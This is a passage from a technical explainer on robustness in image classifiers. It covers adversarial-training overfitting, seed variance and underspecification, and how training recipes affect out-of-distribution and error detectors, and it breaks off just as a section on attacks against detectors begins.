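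Training length is another important hyperparameter, especially in adversarial training. A network can keep improving on altered training images while its accuracy on altered test images falls, which researchers call robust overfitting.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, observed overfitting in adversarial training on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ limits on the perturbation. Stopping training early matched the gains from almost all then-recent improvements to adversarial training. Used alone, other remedies for overfitting, including regularisation and data augmentation, did not do significantly better than early stopping. Some of those published gains may therefore have come from comparing a new method with an older one that had trained for too long.

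To find the right stopping point, developers need to test the model on attacked validation images during training, because accuracy on clean images may peak at a different time.

Weight decay affects overfitting too. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) explains that too little may let the network overfit, while too much can leave the weights so small that the network fits the data poorly.

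Networks trained with different weight decays can have the same clean accuracy but differ in robustness. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), adversarially trained networks with weight decays of 0.0001 and 0.0002 matched the clean accuracy of one with 0.0005, but were less robust. This was still true when the learning rate for the first two was lowered at 40 and 45 epochs, just before they began to overfit, so changing the schedule to avoid overfitting did not make up for the weaker weight decay.

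The paper also found that, in standard training, weight decay affected robustness even when clean accuracy stayed similar. The choice of hyperparameters affected robustness more than it affected clean accuracy, whether or not training included adversarial examples.

### Tuning for clean accuracy alone

Automated tuning software often tries many combinations of hyperparameters and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy. If that accuracy is measured only on clean images, the selection doesn't take robustness into account.

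In Zimmer and Karame's single-network experiment, such a search would choose a learning rate of 0.08 or 0.1, which gave the highest clean accuracy, 95%. At these rates, accuracy was 0% under the transfer attack but 29% and 26%, respectively, under the query attack, among the highest in the experiment. On ImageNet, the learning rate with the best clean accuracy also had the best accuracy under the query attack. Tuning for clean accuracy can therefore help against a query attack without protecting against a transfer attack.

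If several weight-decay values give almost the same clean accuracy, a tuner may pick one because of random variation in the validation score. A tuner that also rewards short training times could favour weak weight decay, which made adversarial training faster but more prone to overfitting in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*.

Adding attacks to the validation score need not add much computation. A query attack on 1,000 images with 500 queries each requires at most 500,000 evaluations of the network, whereas training on 40,000 images for 200 epochs processes eight million images and calculates a gradient for each. Transfer attacks require even less computation once the surrogates exist, because the developer can generate the altered images once and use them to test every candidate.

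If a hyperparameter search uses particular attacks to compare settings, it may find settings that protect against those attacks without making the network more robust in general. Developers should test the chosen network on new images with attacks that the search did not use, including transfer attacks from surrogate models trained with the chosen settings.

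## Random seeds and equally accurate models that behave differently

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce networks that score the same on the standard test but differ by several points on damaged images.

### What a seed controls

The seed controls the initial weights, the order of the images and the random augmentations. In some networks it also controls dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step.

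*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) compares the effects of random initial weights, image order and augmentation by giving each its own seed. Jordan trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 thousands of times. After 64 epochs, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.160 percentage points when all three seeds varied and 0.158 when only the initial weights did. Varying only the order or only the augmentation gave about the same spread. A single source produced clearly less variation than all three together only in short runs.

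Slightly changing a single initial weight can make two networks disagree about as often as if they had been trained with different seeds. Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

### Why the same seed can give a different network

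Computers round after each addition, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting before adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits long sums among parallel threads and may combine the partial sums in a different order each time. A different chip or library version may also use another algorithm for the same layer.

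These rounding differences are usually tiny, but training can amplify them, as it did with the single altered weight. Jordan saw a similar effect when he changed the numerical precision of only the first training step. A library update can also change which random numbers a given seed produces.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) recommend recording the random state of each source of randomness separately, along with the software, the hardware and any settings that make the computation deterministic. They caution that results may still differ between machines. A developer who needs exactly the same classifier later should keep the trained weights.

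### How much room a test score leaves

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out images from the training distribution. In symbols, these classifiers form the set

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f : R_P(f) \le R_{\min} + \epsilon\}$$

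where $R_P(f)$ is the error rate on the training distribution, $R_{\min}$ is the lowest error rate available and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Other papers call this the Rashomon set, and use "predictive multiplicity" for the conflicting predictions of its members.

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can disagree on many images. Suppose each is 76% accurate on 10,000 test images, so each makes 2,400 errors. They agree on every image if they give the same wrong answers on the same images, but they disagree on 4,800 images, or 48%, if their errors never overlap.

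Some model families don't have this problem. Jordan repeatedly trained a regularised linear model, and its accuracy varied by less than 0.01 points because its loss has a single minimum. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) explains that two models trained on the same data can disagree if training is random and the model class is not convex (a blend of two models in the class may fall outside it). Both conditions hold for ordinary neural networks.

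### The spread on ImageNet-C and ObjectNet

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, using different seeds and three ways of initialising the new layer. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour the standard test doesn't cover, including ImageNet-C's corruptions at the highest severity and ObjectNet's unusual views. The table gives average accuracies in percent and standard deviations between networks in percentage points.

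| Test images | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, spread | BiT, average | BiT, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Low contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50s varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. The random choice of test images cannot explain this, since with 50,000 images it would give a spread of at most about 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary images also poorly predicted which networks would do well on corrupted ones.

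The spread on ObjectNet was smaller, so D'Amour and colleagues checked whether randomly distributed errors could produce it. They estimated that such errors would produce a spread at least that large with probability 0.002 for ResNet-50 and below 0.001 for BiT. For standard ImageNet images, the probabilities were 0.203 and 0.474, so the small differences there may be due to chance alone.

D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simple network with random first-layer weights, in the limit of very large networks and datasets. Two such networks have the same error on familiar inputs, but a small shift in the inputs designed against one can triple its error while barely affecting the other. The inputs in this model have no structure that would push the networks towards the same solution. The result is consistent with Stevinson and colleagues' finding that attacks rarely transferred between their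 artificial networks when features varied independently.

### Cameras and skin types

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in their random initial weights at the fine-tuning stage. AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one, varied more between networks on a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. This difference remained in a statistical test (p = 0.007) that accounted for the new camera having only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted risk matches actual risk) on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

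The evidence on skin types is weaker. Ten networks that classified skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall. D'Amour and colleagues compared each type's spread with that of random groups of the same size. A random group had a spread at least as large with probability 0.29 for type II, 0.54 for type III, 0.03 for type IV and 0.42 for type V. If the four tests were independent, at least one result of 0.03 or lower would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The researchers call these results exploratory.

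### Losses that all the networks share

A classifier can also fail under shift because a shortcut improves accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and give the example of surgical ink around suspicious skin lesions. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may use information that isn't in the picture. The most accurate classifier on the training distribution therefore has to use the ink, and retraining with another seed would not help.

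A problem is underspecified when a good classifier is available but testing can't distinguish it from worse ones. Suppose every cow in the training and test images stands on grass, every camel stands on sand, and every animal's shape is easy to read. A rule based on background and a rule based on shape would both score 100%, and networks trained with different seeds may differ in how much they rely on shape. Ten such networks might score from 40% to 80% on new backgrounds, whereas ten with the same structural flaw would score about the same as each other.

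In practice, all runs usually lose accuracy, but some lose more than others. On pixelated images, the ResNet-50s lost 56 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4. If their accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of 50 would be about five points above the average, so choosing the best seed would recover less than a tenth of the loss.

### How often individual predictions change

Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy was about 86%, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points. Yet among networks whose accuracy was within a few points of the best one's, at least two disagreed on up to about half of the test images. On Fashion-MNIST, the share of images with disagreement was typically below 20%.

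This measure, called ambiguity, counts an image even if 99 networks agree and one doesn't. Two randomly chosen networks disagree much less often. If 90 networks label an image "cat" and 10 label it "dog", the image counts fully towards ambiguity, but a random pair has only an 18% chance of disagreeing on it. D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of ResNet-50s disagreed on 16.0% of ImageNet pictures and 50.9% of ObjectNet pictures.

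How often such models disagree varies widely between medical imaging tasks. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, with 50 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture. Within each group, only the initial weights of the last layer differed. The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound, a dataset with only 546 training images.

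These figures may understate the effect of changing the whole seed. The networks trained for at most 15 epochs, and in Jordan's short runs, varying one source of randomness changed the results less than varying all sources together.

In theory, the networks' disagreement rate equals their error rate if their votes are calibrated, so the error rate can be estimated without labels. Calibrated means, for example, that of the images that 30% of the networks call "cat", 30% are cats. Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks had similar rates, with 5.2% disagreement after 128 epochs and 5.6% error after 64. But the ResNet-50s of D'Amour and colleagues misclassified 24.1% of ImageNet pictures and disagreed on only 16.0%, so their disagreement rate would have underestimated their error rate.

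### How much of the variation is test-set noise

Seeds can seem to matter more than they do. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds and found that their accuracies were fairly close together. But according to Jordan, some of Picard's seeds differed by 1.3 points in accuracy, while the top two methods on CIFAR-10 have usually been less than a point apart.

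Jordan tested whether some random seeds produce better networks than others. He trained 60,000 networks for 64 epochs each and split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that scored highest on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their high scores were almost entirely luck with those particular images.

To estimate the real differences between networks, he subtracted the variation that independent errors would cause:

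$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_S$ is a network's error rate on the $n$ test images and $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of networks that misclassify image $i$. On CIFAR-10, the measured standard deviation of $\mathrm{err}_S$ was 0.149 percentage points, and independent errors alone would give 0.145. Taking the square root of the difference between their squares leaves a real spread of only about 0.03 points.

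The spread in true accuracy was larger on shifted images. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet and estimated the spread at 0.034 points for standard images, 0.071 for ImageNetV2, 0.179 for ObjectNet and 0.257 for ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. A group of 50 networks would typically include two whose true accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. Jordan's results support D'Amour and colleagues, though the differences are much smaller than those on pixelated images.

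Jordan also derived a formula for the test-set noise in two-class networks with calibrated votes and little real variation. The standard deviation in accuracy between seeds is about $\sqrt{e/2n}$, where $e$ is the average error rate and $n$ is the number of test images. With 10% error and 1,000 test images, that is 0.7 percentage points.

### Larger and pretrained networks

Large-scale pretraining seems to make individual predictions more stable. Pairs of BiT networks disagreed on 6.4% of ImageNet pictures and 25.3% of ObjectNet pictures, less than half the rates for ResNet-50. But BiT's accuracy varied more than ResNet-50's on low-contrast images and on ObjectNet. All 30 BiT networks started from the same pretrained weights, so the experiment does not show how much a new pretraining run would change the results. BiT dates from around 2020, and newer models may behave differently.

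Adding parameters may not by itself make predictions more stable. Lockfisch and colleagues compared EfficientNet-B0, with 5.3 million parameters, to EfficientNet-B4, with 19.5 million. On retinal scans, the larger network was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed was 9.9 points higher. On X-rays, accuracy and stability hardly changed overall. But about 5% of the X-rays went from stable to unstable or the reverse, so switching networks can make predictions unstable for patients whose predictions were stable before.

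Augmentation also reduces variation between runs. Jordan compared CIFAR-10 networks trained without augmentation to networks trained with augmentation on only a fifth of the images. Both groups averaged 87.5% accuracy, but the variance was 3.5 times as high without augmentation.

### Choosing a model with a validation set

Developers usually train several candidates and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy, even if the validation set is too small to distinguish between them reliably. The best ResNet-50 misclassified 5.1% of the 78 validation images in the breast ultrasound dataset. Under Lockfisch and colleagues' method, which compares confidence intervals, another network would have to misclassify at least 21.8% for the difference to be significant.

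By this method, all but two of the networks in their main experiment were indistinguishable from the best in their group. High validation accuracy often didn't carry over to the test set, and the network used to choose the learning rate was no better than the others. However, the method is conservative, and a test that compares two networks image by image found more differences. In one group trained on abdominal CT scans, only 12.2% of the other networks were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. This figure may overstate the differences, because the researchers picked the best network after seeing all the scores.

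Luck can raise the best score considerably. Suppose a developer trains 100 two-class networks, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and compares them on 1,000 validation images. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best will be about 91.8%, but the extra 1.8 points will disappear on new images.

Under distribution shift, even a huge validation set can lead to the wrong choice of model if it comes from the training distribution. In the version of the cow example where every cow stands on grass, adding more such pictures would never show which network relies on shape.

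### Domain generalisation under equal tuning

Domain-generalisation methods train a model on data from several sources, or domains, to make it work well on an unseen one, such as the sketches in the PACS dataset. Comparisons of these methods are unfair if researchers tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, or use the test domain to choose settings.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a shared testbed whose first release covered nine algorithms, seven datasets and three ways of selecting a model. Each algorithm gets the same kind of random hyperparameter search, repeated three times. Under these conditions, ordinary training on the pooled domains did about as well as the specialised methods, so much of their apparent advantage in earlier papers may have come from differences in tuning and model selection.

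*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that networks with high validation accuracy on the training domains often do poorly on the test domain, and suggests that spurious correlations in the validation images may mislead model selection. Selecting models on the test domain gives quite different results, but developers can't do this without labelled images from that domain. According to the paper, DomainBed recommends that researchers clearly mark any results obtained this way.

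Methods can also be tuned equally but too little. *PGrad* (2023) followed the DomainBed protocol and held out 20% of each training domain for validation, but it tried only two random combinations of settings in each search. A search that small could make a method that needs precise tuning look worse than it is.

### Training and testing more than one network

Training with several seeds shows whether a new training recipe is better or whether its gain came from chance. D'Amour and colleagues found a spread of 2.4 points on pixelated images. With that spread, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so a three-point gain is weak evidence of improvement. With ten runs of each recipe, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 1.1 points.

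Ensembles also make the deployed classifier more stable. Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks trained without augmentation averaged 87.5% accuracy individually, and a large ensemble of them reached 91.2%. Lockfisch and colleagues tested ensembles of two, five and ten networks that gave an answer only when all members agreed. These were more accurate on the images they answered, and usually more consistent with other ensembles of the same size. But they left some images for a person to classify, and stability fell for some ensembles on breast ultrasound. On X-rays, the members often agreed on a wrong answer.

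If developers have labelled images from the conditions of use, they can choose the network that does best on them. But results on a stress test for one condition may be a poor predictor of results for another. Among Jordan's ImageNet networks, accuracy on sketches explained only 0.1% of the variation in accuracy on ObjectNet. Developers should test each expected condition separately and keep some images from each for a final check, since choosing a network by its stress-test results can overfit to those tests too.

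Developers without such images could use the measures of class spread that Chou and colleagues linked to transfer. These measures predicted transfer much better than ordinary accuracy did across five architectures and two training algorithms. The experiments don't show whether the measures would also identify the best network for damaged images of the old classes.

Developers can also report how often their networks disagree. This requires no labels, so they can include images from actual use. The pairwise rate is easier to compare between studies than ambiguity, which tends to grow with the number of networks. Apicella and colleagues recommend treating images on which good networks disagree as uncertain cases instead of giving a single unqualified prediction. This would miss the X-rays that every network misclassifies in the same way.

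## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, and how the training recipe affects it

A developer can find doubtful images by running several networks and checking where they disagree, but an out-of-distribution detector needs only one network. It scores how familiar each image looks, and when the score is too low, the software gives no answer or passes the image to a person. How well this works depends heavily on how the developer trained the classifier, and some training recipes that raise accuracy make detection much worse.

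### Three ways to score an image

Let $S(x)$ be a score that is higher for more familiar images, and $\lambda$ a threshold. The decision rule is

$$G(x) = \begin{cases}\text{accept} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda\\ \text{refuse} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Most of the detectors discussed below are post-hoc, which means that developers add them to a finished classifier without retraining it.

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, which researchers call the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The cat-chicken-dog picture with logits of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0 had a confidence of 0.63. Confidence depends only on the gaps between the logits, so a second picture with logits of −1.0, −2.5 and −2.0 also gets 0.63.

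The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, also reflects how high the logits are overall:

$$S(x) = \ln \sum_i e^{o_i}$$

This gives 2.46 for the first picture and −0.54 for the second. Unfamiliar images tend to produce lower logits, so a threshold between these values would accept the first picture and reject the second. Both scores can be misleading for inputs far from the training data, where a ReLU network's logits usually keep growing.

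A third kind of detector compares an image's features, the numbers that feed the last layer, with the stored features of the training images. The k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) detector measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training image and rejects an input that is too far away. In the earlier fruit example, with $k = 1$ and a limit of 3 units, it would accept an ordinary lemon at (4, 0), which is 2.2 units from the nearest training fruit, and reject the toy at 8.1 units and the melon at 9.2.

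### Setting the threshold

Suppose a developer measures the classifier's confidence on 20 familiar pictures and 5 unfamiliar ones. Ten of the familiar pictures score above 0.91. The other ten score 0.35, 0.52, 0.61, 0.68, 0.74, 0.79, 0.83, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90.

| Confidence on the unfamiliar picture | Familiar pictures that score higher | Accepted at a threshold of 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 20 | No |
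| 0.45 | 19 | No |
| 0.58 | 18 | Yes |
| 0.72 | 16 | Yes |
| 0.91 | 10 | Yes |

Pairing each of the 20 familiar pictures with each of the five unfamiliar ones gives 100 pairs. The familiar picture scores higher in 83 of them, so the AUROC is 83%. A threshold of 0.52 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar pictures, or 95%. It also accepts three of the five unfamiliar ones, which count as false positives, so the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance of familiar inputs (FPR95) is 60%.

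Neither measure depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur, which developers rarely know in advance. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the FPR95 is 30%. The detector rejects 70 of the unfamiliar inputs, but also 495 familiar ones, so only about one rejection in eight is correct. Lowering the threshold would reduce false alarms but let through more unfamiliar inputs.

### Fifty-six recipes for one network

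Earlier studies reported that more accurate classifiers are also better at detecting unfamiliar images, but many of those studies compared different architectures. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on the same ImageNet images but with different training recipes. The eight unfamiliar test sets ranged from images of classes similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

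Averaged over all detectors and test sets, AUROC rose with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38) up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe. Above that, AUROC declined slightly as accuracy rose (correlation −0.08).

The rise comes mostly from adversarially trained networks, so it may not apply to an ordinary classifier that is weak for some other reason. The decline is too slight to predict how well a particular network will detect unfamiliar inputs. For example, a network trained with the augmentation method AugMix and one trained with MixUp had nearly the same accuracy (77.63% and 77.55%), but their average AUROCs were 89.7% and 84.1%.

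The interaction between recipe and detector mattered more than either did alone. It accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the recipe and 7% for the detector. The type of unfamiliar image accounted for 34%. Without the test sets closest to ImageNet, which were hard for every detector, the interaction's share rose to about a third.

SCALE, a detector that rescales the network's features before computing an energy score, had the best average rank. But its results varied widely between recipes, and it did best or nearly best on the original recipe. GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers with those of the training images, came second and was more consistent.

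Krumpl and colleagues suspect that researchers have unintentionally tuned many detectors to the original training recipe by testing them mainly on it. Four vision transformers gave similar results. They were more accurate than the baseline ResNet-50 but no better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Four networks are too few to show how recipe and detector interact in transformers.

### How regularisation compresses the scores

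Ordinary training keeps widening the gap between the correct class's logit and the others, but with MixUp, CutMix or label smoothing, a wider gap eventually stops reducing the loss. If MixUp blends 70% of a cat picture with 30% of a dog picture, the loss is lowest when the network gives the two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The gap between their logits is then $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and a larger gap increases the loss.

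Label smoothing sets a similar limit for unblended images by moving a little of the target probability to the wrong classes. With three classes and 10% smoothing, the targets are 0.933 for the correct class and 0.033 for each of the others, so the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit is 3.3 above the others. Familiar images therefore get less extreme logits. Nothing in this training lowers the logits of unfamiliar images by the same amount, so the two groups can overlap more.

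Krumpl and colleagues measured the overlap using photographs from the nature website iNaturalist as unfamiliar images. The table gives the FPR95 for two detectors, one that scores images by their largest logit and one called ReAct.

| Training recipe | ImageNet accuracy | FPR95, largest logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
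| CutMix | 78.62% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

TorchVision 2 is a newer PyTorch recipe that combines MixUp, CutMix, label smoothing and other techniques. Training with it instead of the original recipe makes the network almost five points more accurate, but ReAct then accepts 88.6% of the unfamiliar photographs as familiar.

In ordinary networks, familiar images produce fairly even feature values, while unfamiliar ones produce lower values on average with some high spikes. ReAct relies on this pattern and clips the spikes, which lowers the scores of unfamiliar images more than those of familiar ones. The newer recipes change the pattern by shrinking the feature values, and TorchVision 2 also makes more than a hundred times as many of them nearly zero.

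Detectors that use distances or feature statistics performed better. For networks trained with strong regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend using detectors such as KNN and GRAM, or testing several detectors on the network. So augmentation that improves accuracy on shifted images can still be a bad choice for a system that refuses inputs based on the size of its logits.

### New classes or a new appearance

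A detector can do well on a standard test without recognising that an object is new. If the unfamiliar pictures come from a different website, they may also differ in framing, colour or resolution, and the detector may respond to those differences instead.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a test set to separate the two effects. It has 31,807 pictures from 637 classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000, taken from the larger collection that also contains those 1,000. They removed ambiguous classes by hand. "Aqualung", for example, is officially a new class, but nearly all its pictures show scuba divers, which are already one of the 1,000 classes.

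They compared these pictures with ImageNet-R, which shows the old classes in new styles. They matched groups of pictures by their distance from the nearest ImageNet picture, measured by a separate network. At similar distances, newer detectors responded more strongly to old classes in a new style than to new classes. The detectors responded strongly to changes in appearance even when attached to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about any class.

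One example shows how this could cause false alarms. Zooming in on a picture of an ostrich left the predicted class unchanged and lowered the confidence only from 1.00 to 0.98. But the picture's rank among the ImageNet-OOD pictures fell by 38.4% with the detector ViM and by 39.6% with ReAct. In tests of nine detectors on 13 architectures, the newer methods were barely better than plain confidence at detecting new classes.

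### Artefacts in the wrong colour

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that most detectors work better when an unfamiliar object resembles the part of the image that matters for the task. The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often missed someone in a black gorilla suit.

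For example, a classifier of skin lesions learns from reddish patches of skin. When doctors' ink marks appeared in the test images, one detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Missed marks matter because the classifier's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on images with black ink and by 20 points on images with purple ink.

An experiment with chest X-rays gives the best evidence that the region of interest causes the effect. Researchers trained classifiers to identify enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. Dark squares were harder to detect than bright ones, with AUROC 6.31% lower on average. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, bright squares were harder to detect than dark ones, with AUROC 4.28% lower on average.

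The study covered 40 detectors. On real skin images with ink or colour charts, AUROC was lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones. The average difference was 7.1 points for detectors based on hidden features and 1.5 points for those based mainly on the classifier's output. Most detectors showed the same pattern when the same charts were recoloured digitally, so differences between the photographs cannot fully explain it.

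A detector whose performance drops less can still be worse overall. On colour charts in dissimilar colours, the best feature-based detector still reached 95.5%, while no output-based detector exceeded 76.5%. These figures use each detector's best settings, which a developer may not be able to find without examples of the artefact.

The likely cause is how some detectors weight the features. The Mahalanobis distance, for instance, divides each deviation by the usual spread in that direction:

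$$d^2 = \sum_k \left(\frac{u_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Here $u_k$ is the image's distance from the average of a class along direction $k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the training images along that direction. Dividing by $\sigma_k$ means that a deviation of 3 counts as 6 if $\sigma_k$ is 0.5, but as 1 if $\sigma_k$ is 3. Anthony and colleagues found that the colour of artefacts tended to show up in directions with a large spread (rank correlation 0.47), so the detector gives it less weight.

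Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several feature-based detectors. The researchers identified these directions using colour charts, and the correction carried over to ink, another artefact in the same dataset. The method still requires example artefacts in several colours. Randomly changing colours during training helped some detectors and harmed others, and the strongest version lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

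### Unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

Rejecting unfamiliar inputs and rejecting likely errors are different goals. If the cat-chicken-dog classifier correctly labels a cartoon cat, a detector of unfamiliar inputs may reject the picture, but an error detector should accept it. If the classifier mislabels an ordinary photograph of a dog as a cat, the error detector should reject the photograph even though it is familiar. Both detectors should reject a fox, because it is unfamiliar and every available label is wrong.

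The table shows how three detectors did on both tasks across the 56 networks in Krumpl and colleagues' study. Each figure is an AUROC.

| Detector | Correctly classified familiar images against unfamiliar ones | Misclassified familiar images against unfamiliar ones | Correct against misclassified familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (MSP) | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
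| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

Confidence is the best of the three at finding errors, and GRAM does no better than chance. For a network with 76% accuracy, combining the first two columns in proportion gives an overall AUROC for unfamiliar images of 85.2% for confidence and 87.9% for KNN. KNN's whole advantage comes from misclassified familiar images, which KNN accepts more often than confidence does. Yang and colleagues reached the same conclusion about newer detectors in general. Accepting these misclassified images raises the score on a test of unfamiliar inputs but lets more errors through.

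In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) avoided this confusion by leaving misclassified familiar images out of their tests of unfamiliar inputs. Scores based on the predicted probabilities were best at finding errors, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. For strongly unfamiliar images, scores based on the geometry of the features did best on convolutional networks, while other methods were more competitive on transformers. The classifiers were trained on small images, with at most a few hundred classes.

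### Predicting errors with CANARY

In selective classification, a system answers only when its score is high enough. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those images. Suppose a classifier makes 20 errors on 100 images. If it refuses the 20 images with the lowest scores, and it was wrong on 12 of them, it makes 8 errors on the remaining 80, which is a risk of 10% at 80% coverage. Averaging the risk over all levels of coverage gives AURC, where lower is better. Excess AURC is AURC minus the lowest value possible for a classifier with the same number of errors.

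Confidence is hard to beat at this task, even though it discards most of what the network has computed. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that the vision transformer ViT-B/16 represents each image with 768 features. Around any given image, confidence responds to small changes in only one direction in that feature space. Yet feature-based detectors often do worse. On shifted images, a KNN detector separated this network's correct answers from its errors with an AUROC of 49.4%, compared with 85.4% for confidence.

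Shin and Kim found that most of what such detectors measure is how clearly an image belongs to a class, which confidence already reflects. Their method, CANARY, therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. In what remains, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class. It then converts both this distance and the confidence into percentiles, $s_r$ and $s_m$, based on correctly classified validation images, and combines them:

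$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$$

The weight $w$ comes from ordinary validation images. With $w = 0.9$, a picture with percentiles of 0.7 for confidence and 0.02 for typicality gets a score of −0.71. A second picture, with percentiles of 0.6 and 0.5, gets −0.53. CANARY would refuse the first picture sooner, although the classifier is more confident about it.

CANARY raised the average AUROC over 77 kinds of shifted images from 85.4% to 85.5% for ViT-B/16, from 85.3% to 85.8% for ConvNeXt-B and from 83.2% to 84.1% for EfficientNet-B4. These small gains tend to be largest where confidence works worst, including on natural shifts such as ImageNet-A.

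Across five networks, CANARY's excess AURC was as good as or better than that of confidence in 382 of 385 comparisons, and the three losses were within the variation between seeds. However, 375 of the comparisons use ImageNet-C's corruptions, many of which are similar, so the count overstates the independent evidence. On CIFAR-100, a different detector did slightly better than CANARY on average.

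These test sets contain only classes that the networks know, so they do not test whether CANARY would detect an image from an unknown class, such as a fox. CANARY also misses errors when the features it examines look typical of the wrong class.

### What the features leave out

Any detector that uses only a classifier's features gives the same score to two pictures that produce the same features. Suppose a classifier trained to tell cows from camels has learned to recognise only backgrounds. A horse on grass then produces the same features as a cow on grass, so no such detector can distinguish the unfamiliar animal from the familiar one.

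One reply is that an error detector may not need information that the classifier ignores. If the colour of a cow's ear tag has no effect on the features, changing it cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one. This reply works for changes that leave the label the same, but not for the horse, whose correct label is different.

Another reply is that real features usually contain more information than the prediction uses. CANARY's gains come from information that the confidence score leaves out. In the skin images, removing a few feature directions made dissimilar artefacts easier to detect, so the features did contain signs of them that the detectors had underweighted. Neither result shows how often features lack the necessary information altogether.

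Detectors can also use earlier layers, which may keep details that the last layers discard. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that this explains why GRAM worked consistently on digits and artificial images. But choosing a layer is difficult because the best layer for detecting one artefact can be the worst for another, according to Anthony and colleagues.

A separate model trained only to recognise familiar images does not depend on the classifier's features. Anthony and colleagues tested five such detectors, which lost an average of 6.8 points on dissimilar colours, about as much as feature-based detectors. But one of the five, which reconstructs images with a diffusion model, showed no drop in any of the three skin-image tests. Separate models can have other weaknesses, such as judging an image mainly by its background.

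### Attacks on the detector

An attacker who wants a wrong answer to get past a detector needs an alteration that satisfies two conditions at once:

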